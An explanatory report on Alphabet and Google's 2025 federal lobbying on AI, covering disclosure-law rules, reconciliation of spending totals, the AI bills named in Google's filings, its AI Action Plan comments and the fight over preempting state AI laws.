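# Alphabet and Google's federal lobbying on AI policy in 2025

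## What do US lobbying disclosures record, and how much did Alphabet report for 2025?

Alphabet Inc. is the American parent company of Google, YouTube and several smaller businesses, including Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Wing, which delivers goods by drone. Like most large American companies, it pays lobbyists to put its case to members of Congress, their staff and senior executive branch officials. In 2025 the company and the federal government had much to discuss about artificial intelligence (AI). Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for a set number of years, and the Trump administration wrote a national policy plan, the AI Action Plan. Export controls, the rules that require a licence to sell advanced AI chips abroad, were also in dispute. Google was in court over remedies, the orders a judge makes after finding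 that a company broke antitrust law.

Most public information about the scale of this lobbying comes from reports that federal law requires companies to file. For 2025, the Google subsidiary that employs the company's lobbyists reported spending about $13.1 million. Issue One reported in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year* that Alphabet as a whole spent $16.62 million. Both figures come from the same kind of filing and cover every subject the company lobbied on, from AI to tax.

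### Who has to register, and what they report

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires those who lobby to register and report every quarter, but it does not limit lobbying. The duty to register depends on who counts as a "lobbyist". The statute's text, as reproduced on the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page, defines a lobbyist as someone whose paid services for a client include more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20 percent of his or her time for that client on lobbying activities over a three-month period. A lobbying contact is a communication to a covered official about legislation, a regulation, an executive order, the running of a federal programme or a nomination that the Senate must confirm. Covered officials include the president, White House staff, senior political appointees, and members of Congress and their aides. "Lobbying activities" include both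 these contacts and the research, planning and coordination behind them. An analyst who writes briefing papers for a colleague's lobbying meetings is therefore doing lobbying work, but she is not a lobbyist if she never contacts an official herself.

An organisation with at least one lobbyist on its staff must register within 45 days, unless its lobbying costs stay at or below $16,000 a quarter. A lobbying firm must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) gives these thresholds and is issued by the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, who receive the filings. The thresholds were $14,000 and $3,000 until the end of 2024, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025). The dollar thresholds hardly matter for a company of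 Alphabet's size, but the 20 percent test does, and it is the source of a dispute over Google's executives.

Whoever registers, called a "registrant", files a quarterly form known as the LD-2 report. A typical example is the *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025, filed on 20 January 2026 by Google Client Services LLC, the subsidiary that has employed Google's in-house federal lobbyists since 2020. The registrant enters one amount for the quarter, a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. For each general issue area, it lists the specific issues and bills, the houses of Congress and agencies it contacted, and the names of the lobbyists, with the government posts that some of them used to hold. Google's areas include advertising, copyright, energy and immigration, and it lists AI bills alongside bills on undersea cables and forest management.

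An LD-2 report gives a single amount for all of that, so readers can't tell how much of the money went on AI. A registrant that lists a bill doesn't have to state whether it wants Congress to pass, reject or amend it. Registrants can also choose among three accounting methods, one based on the LDA's definitions and two on the tax code's, so two companies' totals may not cover exactly the same activities.

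### What the law leaves out

The statute exempts nineteen kinds of communication from the definition of a lobbying contact. One is a reply to a request for public comments in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, if the reply goes to the official named in the notice. Google's written comments on the AI Action Plan fall under this exemption. A company can therefore send the White House all its AI policy proposals in such a reply without making a lobbying contact.

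Another exemption covers communications with an agency about a court case or law enforcement inquiry for which that agency is responsible. Google's lawyers could therefore argue with the Justice Department about antitrust remedies without having to report those contacts. The exemption would not cover the same argument made to a senator. Testimony to a congressional committee, speeches and published articles are also exempt.

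Under the guidance, an exempt communication still counts as a lobbying activity when it supports other contacts that are not exempt. If Google's lobbyists used the arguments from a public comment in meetings on Capitol Hill, some of the cost of writing the comment might belong in the quarterly total. The form has no line showing whether Google counted any of that cost.

### How the same dollar can appear twice

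A company with in-house lobbyists reports its lobbying *expenses*, including salaries, overheads and fees paid to outside firms. An outside firm reports its *income* from each client. The same fees therefore appear in both reports, so adding up every report that mentions a company counts those fees twice.

For example, Waymo reported lobbying expenses of $520,000 for the third quarter of 2025, according to filings tabulated by LegiList. The law firm Holland & Knight reported $80,000 of income from Waymo for the same quarter, in a filing held by the U.S. Senate (2025). Waymo's $520,000 should already include that $80,000, so adding the two to get $600,000 would count the law firm's fee twice.

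Google also hires outside lobbying firms. A 2025 report held by the House Clerk names Google Client Services as a client of Off Hill Strategies, a Florida firm, and Congress.wiki's *Google Client Services LLC* page lists about $200,000 in reported income from Google for that firm over four filings. Quiver Quantitative's *Lobbying Update* records a separate $45,000 filing for the first quarter of 2025, with AI among its subjects. The Madison Group reported the same amount from Google for the second quarter of 2026, according to U.S. Senate (2026) records. These fees should not be added to Google Client Services' own total.

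Outside firms' income does need to be counted for a company with no registered lobbyists on its staff, because the company's spending appears nowhere else. A careful total for a group like Alphabet therefore adds up the expenses of every in-house registrant, and includes outside firms' income only for subsidiaries that do not report for themselves.

### From $13.10 million to $16.62 million

Google Client Services reported $3.17 million for the second quarter of 2025 and $3.35 million for the fourth, according to Quiver Quantitative, a site that tracks filings. Axios gives a rounded $3 million for the first quarter and, in *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, $3.6 million for the third. These amounts agree with the annual total of $13.10 million in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. If that total is exact, the first and third quarters together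 came to $6.58 million. The article attributes the $13.10 million to Alphabet, but it covers only one subsidiary, Google Client Services.

Waymo files its own reports. It reported $520,000 for each of the first three quarters and $660,000 for the fourth, for a total of $2.22 million. Together the two registrants reported $15.32 million, which is $1.30 million less than Issue One's total.

Issue One also published running totals during the year, and they help to locate the difference. Minkin, in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes, Big Tech's Lobbying*, gave Alphabet's spending for the first half as $7.8 million. Minkin (2025), in *As Big Tech Gears Up for the 2026 Midterms, Its Lobbying Operations*, gave $12.2 million for the first nine months. Subtracting what Google Client Services and Waymo reported leaves the following, in millions of dollars:

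| | First half | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, by Issue One's count | 7.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 16.62 |
| Google Client Services | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.35 | 13.10 |
| Waymo | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 2.22 |
| Remainder | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.30 |

The remainder is fairly even across the year, although rounding makes the smaller figures slightly less precise. This suggests ongoing arrangements rather than one large contract. Lobbying for Wing, the drone company, is probably part of it. A filing with the Clerk of the House of Representatives shows that Holland & Knight has registered to lobby for Wing. Black Diamond Strategies, a Texas firm, has also registered. Congress.wiki's *Wing Aviation LLC* page lists quarterly reports by Holland & Knight but none by Wing itself, so a count of Alphabet's lobbying should add this spending.

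Double counting could also produce a gap of this size. Holland & Knight's fee from Waymo would total $320,000 over a year if it held steady, and McLarty Inbound, which lobbied for Waymo on trade, reported $230,000 over five filings up to January 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *Waymo LLC* page. With the fees of Google's outside firms added, few more would be needed to reach $1.30 million.

Issue One's figures for other companies make that explanation less likely. Its $2.99 million for OpenAI equals the sum of the four quarterly amounts that Axios reported, and its $26.29 million for Meta matches Bloomberg's figure. Neither total seems to include additional fees for outside firms. If Issue One treated Alphabet the same way, the $1.30 million belongs to other Alphabet companies, including Wing. But Issue One does not list the filings it added up, so this part of its total remains untraced.

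The figure to use for the cost of Google's own lobbying is $13.10 million. The $16.62 million figure is a reasonable estimate for Alphabet as a whole, but much of the difference has little to do with Google's AI models. All 30 Waymo filings in LegiList's table include transportation as an issue.

### Compared with 2024 and with other companies

The growth rate also depends on whether the figure covers Google or all of Alphabet. Google disclosed $12.3 million in spending for 2024, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Google 'Shell Game' Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View*, so the subsidiary's total rose by about 6.5 percent in 2025. Issue One reports a rise of nearly 12 percent for Alphabet, which implies a 2024 total of about $14.9 million. More than half of Alphabet's increase of roughly $1.8 million came from outside Google's own lobbying office. Google Client Services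 accounts for about $0.8 million of the increase, and Waymo, which went from $1.74 million to $2.22 million, accounts for about $0.5 million. Growth in the untraced remainder accounts for the rest.

The figures below compare Alphabet's 2025 total with those of other technology companies, in millions of dollars. The Amazon and Google Client Services figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and the others come from Issue One.

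| | 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | up about 8% |
| Amazon | 17.89 | not given |
| Alphabet, all companies | 16.62 | up nearly 12% |
| Google Client Services alone | 13.10 | up about 6.5% |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | down 2% |
| Nvidia | 4.95 | nearly eight times as much |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | up roughly 70% |

Alphabet ranks third on either basis, but its gap with Amazon depends on which is used. Amazon's $17.89 million is consistent with the sum of the quarterly amounts in Axios' reports, which count only Google Client Services for Google, so the fairer comparison is with $13.10 million. Coverage is also uneven among the smaller totals in the table. Axios noted at the time that OpenAI's nonprofit arm reported a separate $150,000 for the second quarter, which Issue One's total for OpenAI appears to leave out.

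Alphabet's spending has been even higher in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports $4.13 million for the first quarter, and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports $5.3 million for the second. However, Google Client Services' own first-quarter amount, $2.86 million according to Quiver Quantitative, was a little lower than a year earlier.

Both groups that compiled these counts advocate for a cause. Raw Story describes Issue One as a bipartisan nonprofit that works to reduce the influence of money in politics, and Issue One uses its analyses to call on Congress to hold technology companies to account. The Tech Transparency Project investigates large technology companies and is part of the nonprofit watchdog Campaign for Accountability. The groups' dollar totals can be checked by adding up the amounts in public filings, but their conclusions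 about motive and legality need more care.

### The executives outside the count

Google disclosed $21.2 million in lobbying spending in 2018, the most of any US corporation. The figure fell to $11.8 million in 2019 and $7.5 million in 2020. It has risen since but remains far below the 2018 peak. In August 2025, the Tech Transparency Project published an explanation for part of the fall.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act's 20 percent test decides whether an employer must register, but under the guidance it does not apply to what a registered employer then reports. If a registered company's chief executive spends two days lobbying on Capitol Hill, the company must include in its total the matching share of the executive's pay and benefits, plus travel and overheads, even though the executive falls far short of qualifying as a lobbyist. For most of its history, Google included its executives' lobbying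 in the total it reported.

Early in 2020, Google moved its in-house lobbyists into a new subsidiary, Google Client Services. After that, nobody left at Google itself spent at least 20 percent of their time on lobbying, and the company reasoned that it no longer had to register. Google's executives do not work for the subsidiary, so it had no costs to report for their lobbying. The Tech Transparency Project attributes this account of the company's reasoning to unnamed current and former Google employees. Google reported $1.8 million in lobbying spending for the first quarter under the new arrangement, down from $2.74 million the quarter before and $3.36 million a year earlier.

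To suggest how much money might be missing, the group used the 2022 pay of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who received nearly $226 million. One week of that pay is at least $4.3 million, about a third of what Google Client Services reported for 2025. The example is hypothetical, since the group does not show that Pichai spent a week lobbying in any year. Google declined to say how much executive lobbying has gone unreported. The figure also depends on stock awards, which lobbying lawyers told the group a company must count, and it would be lower in a year with a smaller award. Still, with pay that high, even a day or two of meetings would noticeably raise the total in a quarterly report.

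William Luneburg, a law professor at the University of Pittsburgh who co-edited the American Bar Association's lobbying manual, told the group that the arrangement is "a shell game that the Act doesn't permit". He argues that because Google directs the subsidiary, and the subsidiary lobbies only on matters that affect Google, it should file consolidated reports covering the employees of both. He also objects that the subsidiary names itself as its client when the real client is Google. Google replied that the subsidiary was "a technical change that aligns with how other companies report" and that it complies fully with the law. The company attributed the lower totals to several causes, including the pandemic and a reorganisation of its government affairs staff.

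By the Tech Transparency Project's own numbers, the subsidiary can explain only part of the fall in reported spending. Of the $13.7 million fall between 2018 and 2020, $9.4 million came in 2019, before Google moved the lobbyists. Google dropped twelve outside firms that year, but it had paid them only $1.8 million in 2018, so most of the 2019 fall has some other cause. Bloomberg Law's *Google Finds Workaround for Lobbying Rules That Omits Big Bosses* (2025) reports that Google's leaders were by then tired of the press calling the company the top corporate spender. That gave them a motive to cut the reported total by any available means, not just through the subsidiary.

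The group's comparison with other companies is harder for Google to answer. The group looked at several companies that, like Google, had moved their registration to an entity with "services" in its name, and found no significant drop in reported spending at any of them. The lobbying lawyers it interviewed knew of a handful of companies with such subsidiaries, but none that had used one to remove executives' lobbying from its reports. If that is right, Google may be unusual in that a common structure lowered its reported total.

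The legal dispute is unresolved. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House can issue guidance but not binding opinions, and the US Attorney for the District of Columbia is responsible for enforcement. The 2018 total of $21.2 million included the time of Google's executives, unlike the 2025 total of $13.10 million, so the filings cannot show whether Google now spends less on lobbying than it did at its peak.

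## Which AI matters did Google's 2025 filings name?

Google Client Services reported lobbying on AI from the start of 2025, at first mostly in general terms. Its first-quarter *Lobbying Report*, filed on 21 April, lists subjects such as "Generative AI and copyright", "AI tools for education" and "Health & AI", but only two bills with AI in their titles. The second-quarter issue list, which Quiver Quantitative reproduces, includes six such bills. The fourth-quarter *Lobbying Report* includes thirteen, along with several bills on chips, chatbots and deepfakes without AI in their titles. These entries do not show whether Google wanted the bills to pass.

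### The AI bills, by subject

The table shows the main bills and the quarter in which Google first listed each one. "By Q4" means that a bill is not on the second-quarter list but is on the fourth-quarter one, so Google may have added it in either the third or fourth quarter.

| Subject | Bill | What it would do | First listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and standards | CREATE AI Act | Give researchers shared computing power and data through a national AI research resource | Q2 |
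| | TEST AI Act | Set up federal testbeds for evaluating AI systems | Q2 |
| | VET AI Act | Have the federal standards institute write voluntary guidelines for outside checks of AI systems | Q2 |
| Model transparency | AI Foundation Model and Transparency Act | Make developers disclose information about how they train large general-purpose models | by Q4 |
| Whistleblowers | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protect workers who report AI dangers or violations from retaliation | by Q4 |
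| Copyright and replicas | NO FAKES Act | Give people rights over digital replicas of their voice and likeness | Q1 |
| | Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act | Make developers tell the Copyright Office which protected works they trained on | Q1 |
| Chatbots and children | GUARD Act | Ban AI companions for minors and require age checks | by Q4 |
| | CHAT Act | Require age checks, and a parent's consent before a minor uses a companion chatbot | by Q4 |
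| | SAFE Bots Act | Make chatbot providers tell minors that they are talking to an AI | by Q4 |
| | PROACTIVE AI Data Act | Encourage developers to screen training data for child abuse images | by Q4 |
| Elections | Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates | by Q4 |
| Chips | Chip Security Act | Require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips | Q2 |
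| | Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to the use of chips from abroad through the cloud | by Q4 |
| | GAIN AI Act | Make US chipmakers offer chips to US buyers before foreign ones | by Q4 |
| Energy | SPEED Act | Limit environmental reviews of projects that need federal permits | by Q4 |

Most of the AI bills Google added in the second quarter would fund research or produce voluntary guidance. Bills it added later would more often impose legal duties on AI companies, such as checking users' ages or disclosing training data. Copyright is an exception, because from the first quarter on Google listed two bills that would bind developers or platforms.

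### How the list grew during the year

The consumer safety section grew the most, from eight bills in the first quarter to ten in the second and thirty-one in the fourth. Most of the new bills concern children online. They include the chatbot bills in the table and the AWARE Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission publish educational material about chatbots for families and schools.

Much of this growth comes from bills that Google could not have listed in the spring because nobody had introduced them yet. The House numbers bills in the order members introduce them. The highest House number on the second-quarter list is 3447, while thirteen of the new consumer safety bills have numbers between 6253 and 6499, and the House version of the GAIN AI Act is H.R. 5885.

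Two other additions, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) and the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), were already before Congress in the second quarter, because their numbers are lower than those of other bills on Google's list for that quarter. Google took them up, or at least began to report them, some time after they were introduced. The timing is notable for the Remote Access Security Act because Google rents out computing power through its cloud business.

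Google Client Services' reported spending rose by less than 6 percent between the second and fourth quarters, while the number of consumer safety bills it listed tripled, so a longer list does not mean a matching increase in effort. Some entries also appear to be carried over from earlier filings. Google listed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 in the first, second and fourth quarters of 2025, although it had become law in December 2024. It also listed the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024, which lapsed with the previous Congress. Google may have lobbied on how agencies carry out the law or on a successor to the bill, or its staff may have copied old entries forward. A single entry is therefore weak evidence of active lobbying in that quarter, though a new entry is somewhat stronger.

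By its second-quarter 2026 *Lobbying Report*, Google had added two more chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the SAFE Chips Act, and about a dozen bills on AI skills and jobs. In 2025, the closest entries on jobs were general, such as "Future of work" and "Digital skilling/Workforce development".

### Energy and defence

Google's energy and defence entries do not mention AI, although both areas matter to its AI business. The energy entries cover power lines, permitting reform and geothermal power. Faster permits for power projects would help Google expand its many data centres, which need large amounts of electricity.

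By the fourth quarter Google had added an entry for the "SPEED Act", with the number H.R. 3838. That number belongs to a House defence procurement bill whose title has the same initials. Google almost certainly meant the permitting bill, H.R. 4776, because the entry is listed under energy. The filing does not give Google's position, but Cama (2025), in *Google hires firm to lobby on permitting*, reports that Google supported H.R. 4776, which the House passed in December with mainly Republican votes. The bill would limit reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before they approve it.

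Under defence, Google listed the Commercial Cloud Enterprise, a cloud computing contract for US intelligence agencies, and the annual defence authorisation bills, which cover many subjects. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), lawmakers dropped provisions from the fiscal year 2026 bill that would have restricted sales of AI chips to China. Google listed that bill in the fourth quarter, but its entry does not show whether its lobbyists discussed the chip provisions, military purchases of AI or something else.

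### The missing moratorium and AI Action Plan

The words "moratorium", "preemption" (federal law overriding state law) and "AI Action Plan" do not appear in Google's issue lists for the first, second or fourth quarter. They would have been most likely to appear in the first quarter, when the administration took comments on the AI Action Plan, and the second, when Congress debated the moratorium on state AI laws.

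Google listed H.R. 1, the budget bill that for a time contained the moratorium, in the second and fourth quarters. This does not show that Google lobbied on the moratorium, because the company also had a large tax interest in the bill. Under tax, Google listed the write-off of research costs and the treatment of "foreign-derived intangible income", which is income that US companies earn abroad from assets such as patents and software. H.R. 1 changed the rules on both. Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) for Google, effective from 1 February, covers the same tax questions but not AI.

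Other organisations were more specific about the same bill. The second-quarter *Lobbying Report* filed from the San Francisco address of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists H.R. 1's "provisions related to artificial intelligence". In Congress.wiki's *2025 third_quarter Filing*, another registrant names the "AI moratorium" among the parts of H.R. 1 it lobbied on. Anthropic also lobbied on the AI Action Plan in the third quarter, according to Axios. The form has room for this detail, so Google's entries could have been more specific, but their vagueness is not evidence either way about whether the company joined the moratorium debate.

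Google's list of the bodies it contacted is just as short. Its first- and fourth-quarter reports list only the House and Senate, even for entries on "export administration and licensing", which the Commerce Department handles. Anthropic's second-quarter contacts included the White House, the Commerce Department and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president.

The subsidiary reported no executive branch contacts, but Google could still have put its views to the administration through its exempt written comments or through executives outside the subsidiary.

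### The outside firms

The outside firms' reports add little detail on AI. Off Hill Strategies, the Florida firm, reported $50,000 in income from Google for each of the first and fourth quarters of 2025, under two headings: science and technology, and labour and antitrust. Congress.wiki summarises the firm's subjects for Google as privacy, cybersecurity, AI and Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from some liability for what users post.

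The Madison Group probably submitted the separate $45,000 filing for the first quarter, because its 2026 report in U.S. Senate records uses nearly the same wording and adds data centres. The 2025 entries reproduced by Quiver Quantitative include antitrust, patent reform and copyright, but their only mention of AI is the phrase "Issues pertaining to AI". If both firms' fees stayed the same, Google paid them about $380,000 in 2025, roughly 3 percent of what Google Client Services reported spending.

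Google also used Jeffries Strategies, whose founder, E. Stewart Jeffries, once worked on public policy at Google and before that advised House Judiciary Committee Republicans on antitrust. Bloomberg Government found that all of the firm's disclosed 2025 revenue came from clients in AI or with AI policy issues. The other clients were Amazon, Meta and Uber. The finding doesn't show how much of the firm's work concerned AI, since a company with AI interests may hire a former antitrust counsel for an antitrust problem.

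Google hired two more lobbying firms late in the year. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, reports that Google registered Rubin, Turnbull & Associates in October to lobby on science and technology. Cama reports that Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid disclosed in December that it would lobby for Google on "issues related to permitting reform". The firm's team includes David Peluso, former chief of staff to Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The firm registered days after the House passed the SPEED Act, when lawmakers were seeking a wider deal on permits and the power grid.

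### Why nobody can put a dollar figure on it

Each report gives one total amount without dividing it by issue, and the staff list does not make a breakdown possible. The fourth-quarter *Lobbying Report* names seven lobbyists for the whole company. All seven worked on the science section, which contains most of the AI research bills, but they also worked on energy and child safety, and the filing does not give their hours.

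Estimates of AI lobbying spending depend largely on how analysts divide the money between AI and other issues. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts lobbying firms' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million for 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. It names Google, Microsoft and Meta as the leading spenders. To get the total, the analysts searched the firms' filings for keywords and added up the income on those that matched.

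This method can overstate AI lobbying because it counts a firm's whole fee even if the firm also lobbied on taxes and copyright, and because it uses broad keywords, including "big data", "smart glasses" and "internet of things". It also understates AI lobbying by leaving out every report that a company files for its own staff. For Google, that removes the $13.10 million reported by Google Client Services and leaves only the outside firms' fees. Bloomberg Government acknowledges these limits in its note on methods, including that the amounts may not be fully attributable to AI.

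Estimates of the AI share of Google's own fourth-quarter amount, $3.35 million, can vary by a factor of nineteen depending on the counting rule. Counting the whole filing because it mentions AI gives the full $3.35 million. Congress.wiki instead splits each filing's amount evenly among its issues, which would assign about $176,000 to each of the nineteen issue areas in Google's filing. Six of those areas mention AI by name, so the AI share would be about $1.06 million, or about $176,000 if only the science section were counted. Nothing in the filing favors one of these estimates over the others.

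Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter regulation of AI, avoids the problem by counting lobbyists. Its report *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found 3,570 who reported work on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025. That was 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Google and Waymo, counted together, were not among the top seven clients and so had at most 45.

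A headcount is also distorted, because one mention of AI in one quarter counts the same as a year of full-time work. Tanglis and O'Grady also warn that their keyword search misses lobbying that filers describe in other terms, such as "energy infrastructure" for work on data centres. Google's 2025 entries on power lines and permitting are examples that a search for AI would miss.

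## What did Google ask for on the AI Action Plan and on state AI laws?

Google set out its positions in a 12-page document it sent to the White House in March 2025, *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Its quarterly filings do not give them. The document answered the administration's public request for ideas for the AI Action Plan, so it did not count as a lobbying contact. On state AI laws, Google asked for something narrower than the moratorium the House passed two months later, so the document does not show whether the company wanted that moratorium.

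### The March 2025 response

Google put electricity first, calling a possible shortage of new energy supply the "core constraint" on AI infrastructure in the near term. It cited a projection that AI data centres' power demand would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. It asked for reform of permits and transmission, closer links between regional grids, and government help to reduce the risk of investing in new kinds of power generation. It also wanted "balanced" export controls. For researchers, it sought faster funding, wider access to computing power, datasets and advanced models, and more partnerships with the national laboratories.

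Google's requests on government purchasing are directly relevant to its sales of cloud and AI services. Google asked agencies to speed up security approvals, accept one another's approvals and buy from several vendors whose systems work together. It also suggested action against "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices" and warned of "legacy vendors", without naming any. All of these changes would help a company trying to win government customers from established software suppliers.

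Google's copyright request concerns the material used to train AI models. US law allows some uses of protected works without permission, under a doctrine called fair use. Some other countries have exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. Google argued that such rules let developers train on publicly available works "without significantly impacting rightsholders" and avoid long, unpredictable negotiations. It offered no evidence on the impact, although the effect on the market for a work is one of the factors US courts weigh when deciding whether a use is fair.

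The company has since kept to this position. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) compares training to an art student walking through a gallery, and argues that the test under copyright law should be whether a model's output copies a work. It also says website owners should be able to use a machine-readable tag to keep their content out of training. The paper links to YouTube's endorsement of the NO FAKES Act, the digital replicas bill in the company's 2025 filings, so the company's position on that bill is public.

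In its March response, Google made two other requests about obstacles to training and building models. It wanted a federal privacy law that treats publicly available information differently from personal data. It also wanted to protect inter partes review, a procedure in which the Patent Office re-examines patents it has granted, and cited a study suggesting that nearly 40 percent of software-related patents may have been granted in error.

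Google asked the government to regulate AI through existing rules for each sector and to intervene directly only where "demonstrably necessary". It noted that an autocorrect feature does not carry the risks of a tool in an emergency room. Google wanted any legal duties to fall on whoever controls the step they apply to, so that a model's developer would not be responsible for misuse by customers. It opposed disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets. It also asked for AI training in schools and workplaces, and for easier recruitment of foreign experts.

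Google wanted the United States to promote common technical standards abroad, along with a norm of "home government" testing. Under that norm, a developer would have its most capable models assessed in its own country, and other governments would accept the results instead of running their own tests. Within the United States, Google proposed that the Commerce Department and its standards institute, NIST, develop voluntary evaluations for major risks.

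Finally, Google asked the administration to support preemption of state laws "that affect frontier AI models", meaning the most capable models of the day. It called this "properly a federal prerogative" and tied it to national security. In its public summary, Google likewise limited its request to state rules on "frontier AI development". This limit may be looser than it looks, because a state law on chatbots for children also affects a frontier model if the chatbot runs on one. Google did not explain in its response whether it wanted laws like that preempted.

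### How the Action Plan compares

The administration published The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in July. The table sets Google's main requests beside it.

| Google's request | What the Action Plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and more power for data centres | Lighter environmental review, federal land for data centres, grid upgrades | Adopted |
| Computing power and data for researchers | A lasting version of the pilot national AI research resource, new scientific datasets | Adopted |
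| Federal ability to test frontier models for security risks | Evaluations by a Commerce Department centre, in partnership with developers | Adopted |
| Training in AI skills | Priority for AI skills in education and workforce funding | Adopted |
| Simpler purchasing from several vendors | A shared system for choosing among models, but nothing on bundling | In part |
| Regulation by risk, under existing law | A review of federal rules that hinder AI, but no general principle of proportion to risk | In part |
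| International standards and shared testing | Support for pro-innovation approaches in standards bodies, but no mutual acceptance of tests | In part |
| Preemption of state laws on frontier models | Limits on federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules, but no call for preemption | In part |
| Fair use and text-and-data mining | Nothing | Left out |
| A federal privacy law, patent review, recruitment of foreign experts | Nothing | Left out |

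The plan differs most from Google's wording when it addresses state laws. The administration told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funding, and asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to examine whether state AI rules interfere with its work. These measures cover all kinds of state AI rules, not only those on frontier models, but they leave the state laws in force. The administration also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws.

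Google had asked agencies not to create special purchasing requirements for products just because they contain AI. One part of the administration's plan conflicts with that request. It calls for the government to buy large language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are free of "top-down ideological bias".

The matches between Google's requests and the plan do not show that Google caused anything in it. NITRD, the federal office that helped collect the comments, published 10,068 responses. OpenAI submitted a similar document on the same day as Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google submits AI policy suggestions to the White House* (2025). Some of the policies were under way before Google wrote. President Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January and set up an energy council in February. Google also framed its requests in the administration's terms,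 quoting Vice President Vance on the first page, so some of the matches may exist because Google followed the White House.

Copying would be hard to detect because Google's response allows the government to reuse its contents without attribution, and the plan's footnotes cite laws, orders and official documents, not comments. An unusual request that reappeared in the plan would be a better sign of influence, but Google's more unusual requests, such as those on bundling, patent review and mutual acceptance of tests, are missing from it. Many respondents could have shared the ideas that were adopted, such as faster permits and research computing.

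### The moratorium, from the House bill to the executive order

While the White House was drafting the plan, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into H.R. 1, the budget bill that Google listed in its filings. The House passed the bill in May 2025. According to *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung 2026), the ban covered AI models and systems in general. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel 2025) tested the ban's broad wording against state laws already in force in five areas, including children's online safety and governments' own use of AI. Most of these areas have little to do with the frontier models in Google's request.

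Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed tying the ban to federal funds for rural broadband, which states could lose if they kept regulating AI. The bill was moving under budget rules that let it pass without Democratic votes. Those rules favour provisions that concern federal spending, so a funding condition fitted them better than a plain ban.

The proposal split Republicans. According to AppleInsider, Senator Thom Tillis backed it, while Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against unauthorised AI use in the music industry. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill, said she had not known it contained the ban and would have voted no if she had. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill*, 2025).

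Supporters of blocking state AI laws tried again in the autumn. By 17 November, House Republican leaders were considering using the annual defence bill to do so, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise confirmed that leaders were "still looking at trying to do that", in a news report circulated by Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against the large technology companies. Trump called the same week for "one Federal Standard". Within days, leading Republicans had rejected the proposal, according to Nusca (2025) in *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*. Congress did not enact it.

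Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of the federal broadband money, reviving Cruz's approach and applying the Action Plan's idea about funding. It directed the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue a policy statement on preemption.

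Whether a president can do this is in dispute. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues in Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* that the FCC has authority only over certain communications providers, which do not include AI developers. He also doubts that the Commerce Department can attach the broadband condition on its own, because Cruz had sought a law to impose it. The second argument is weaker, since members of Congress sometimes propose laws to confirm powers that already exist.

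States were increasingly regulating AI by June 2026 despite the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI Act, the order's best-known target, with a lighter law in May 2026, before any court decided the suits brought over the act by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law can override laws like Colorado's by implication where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

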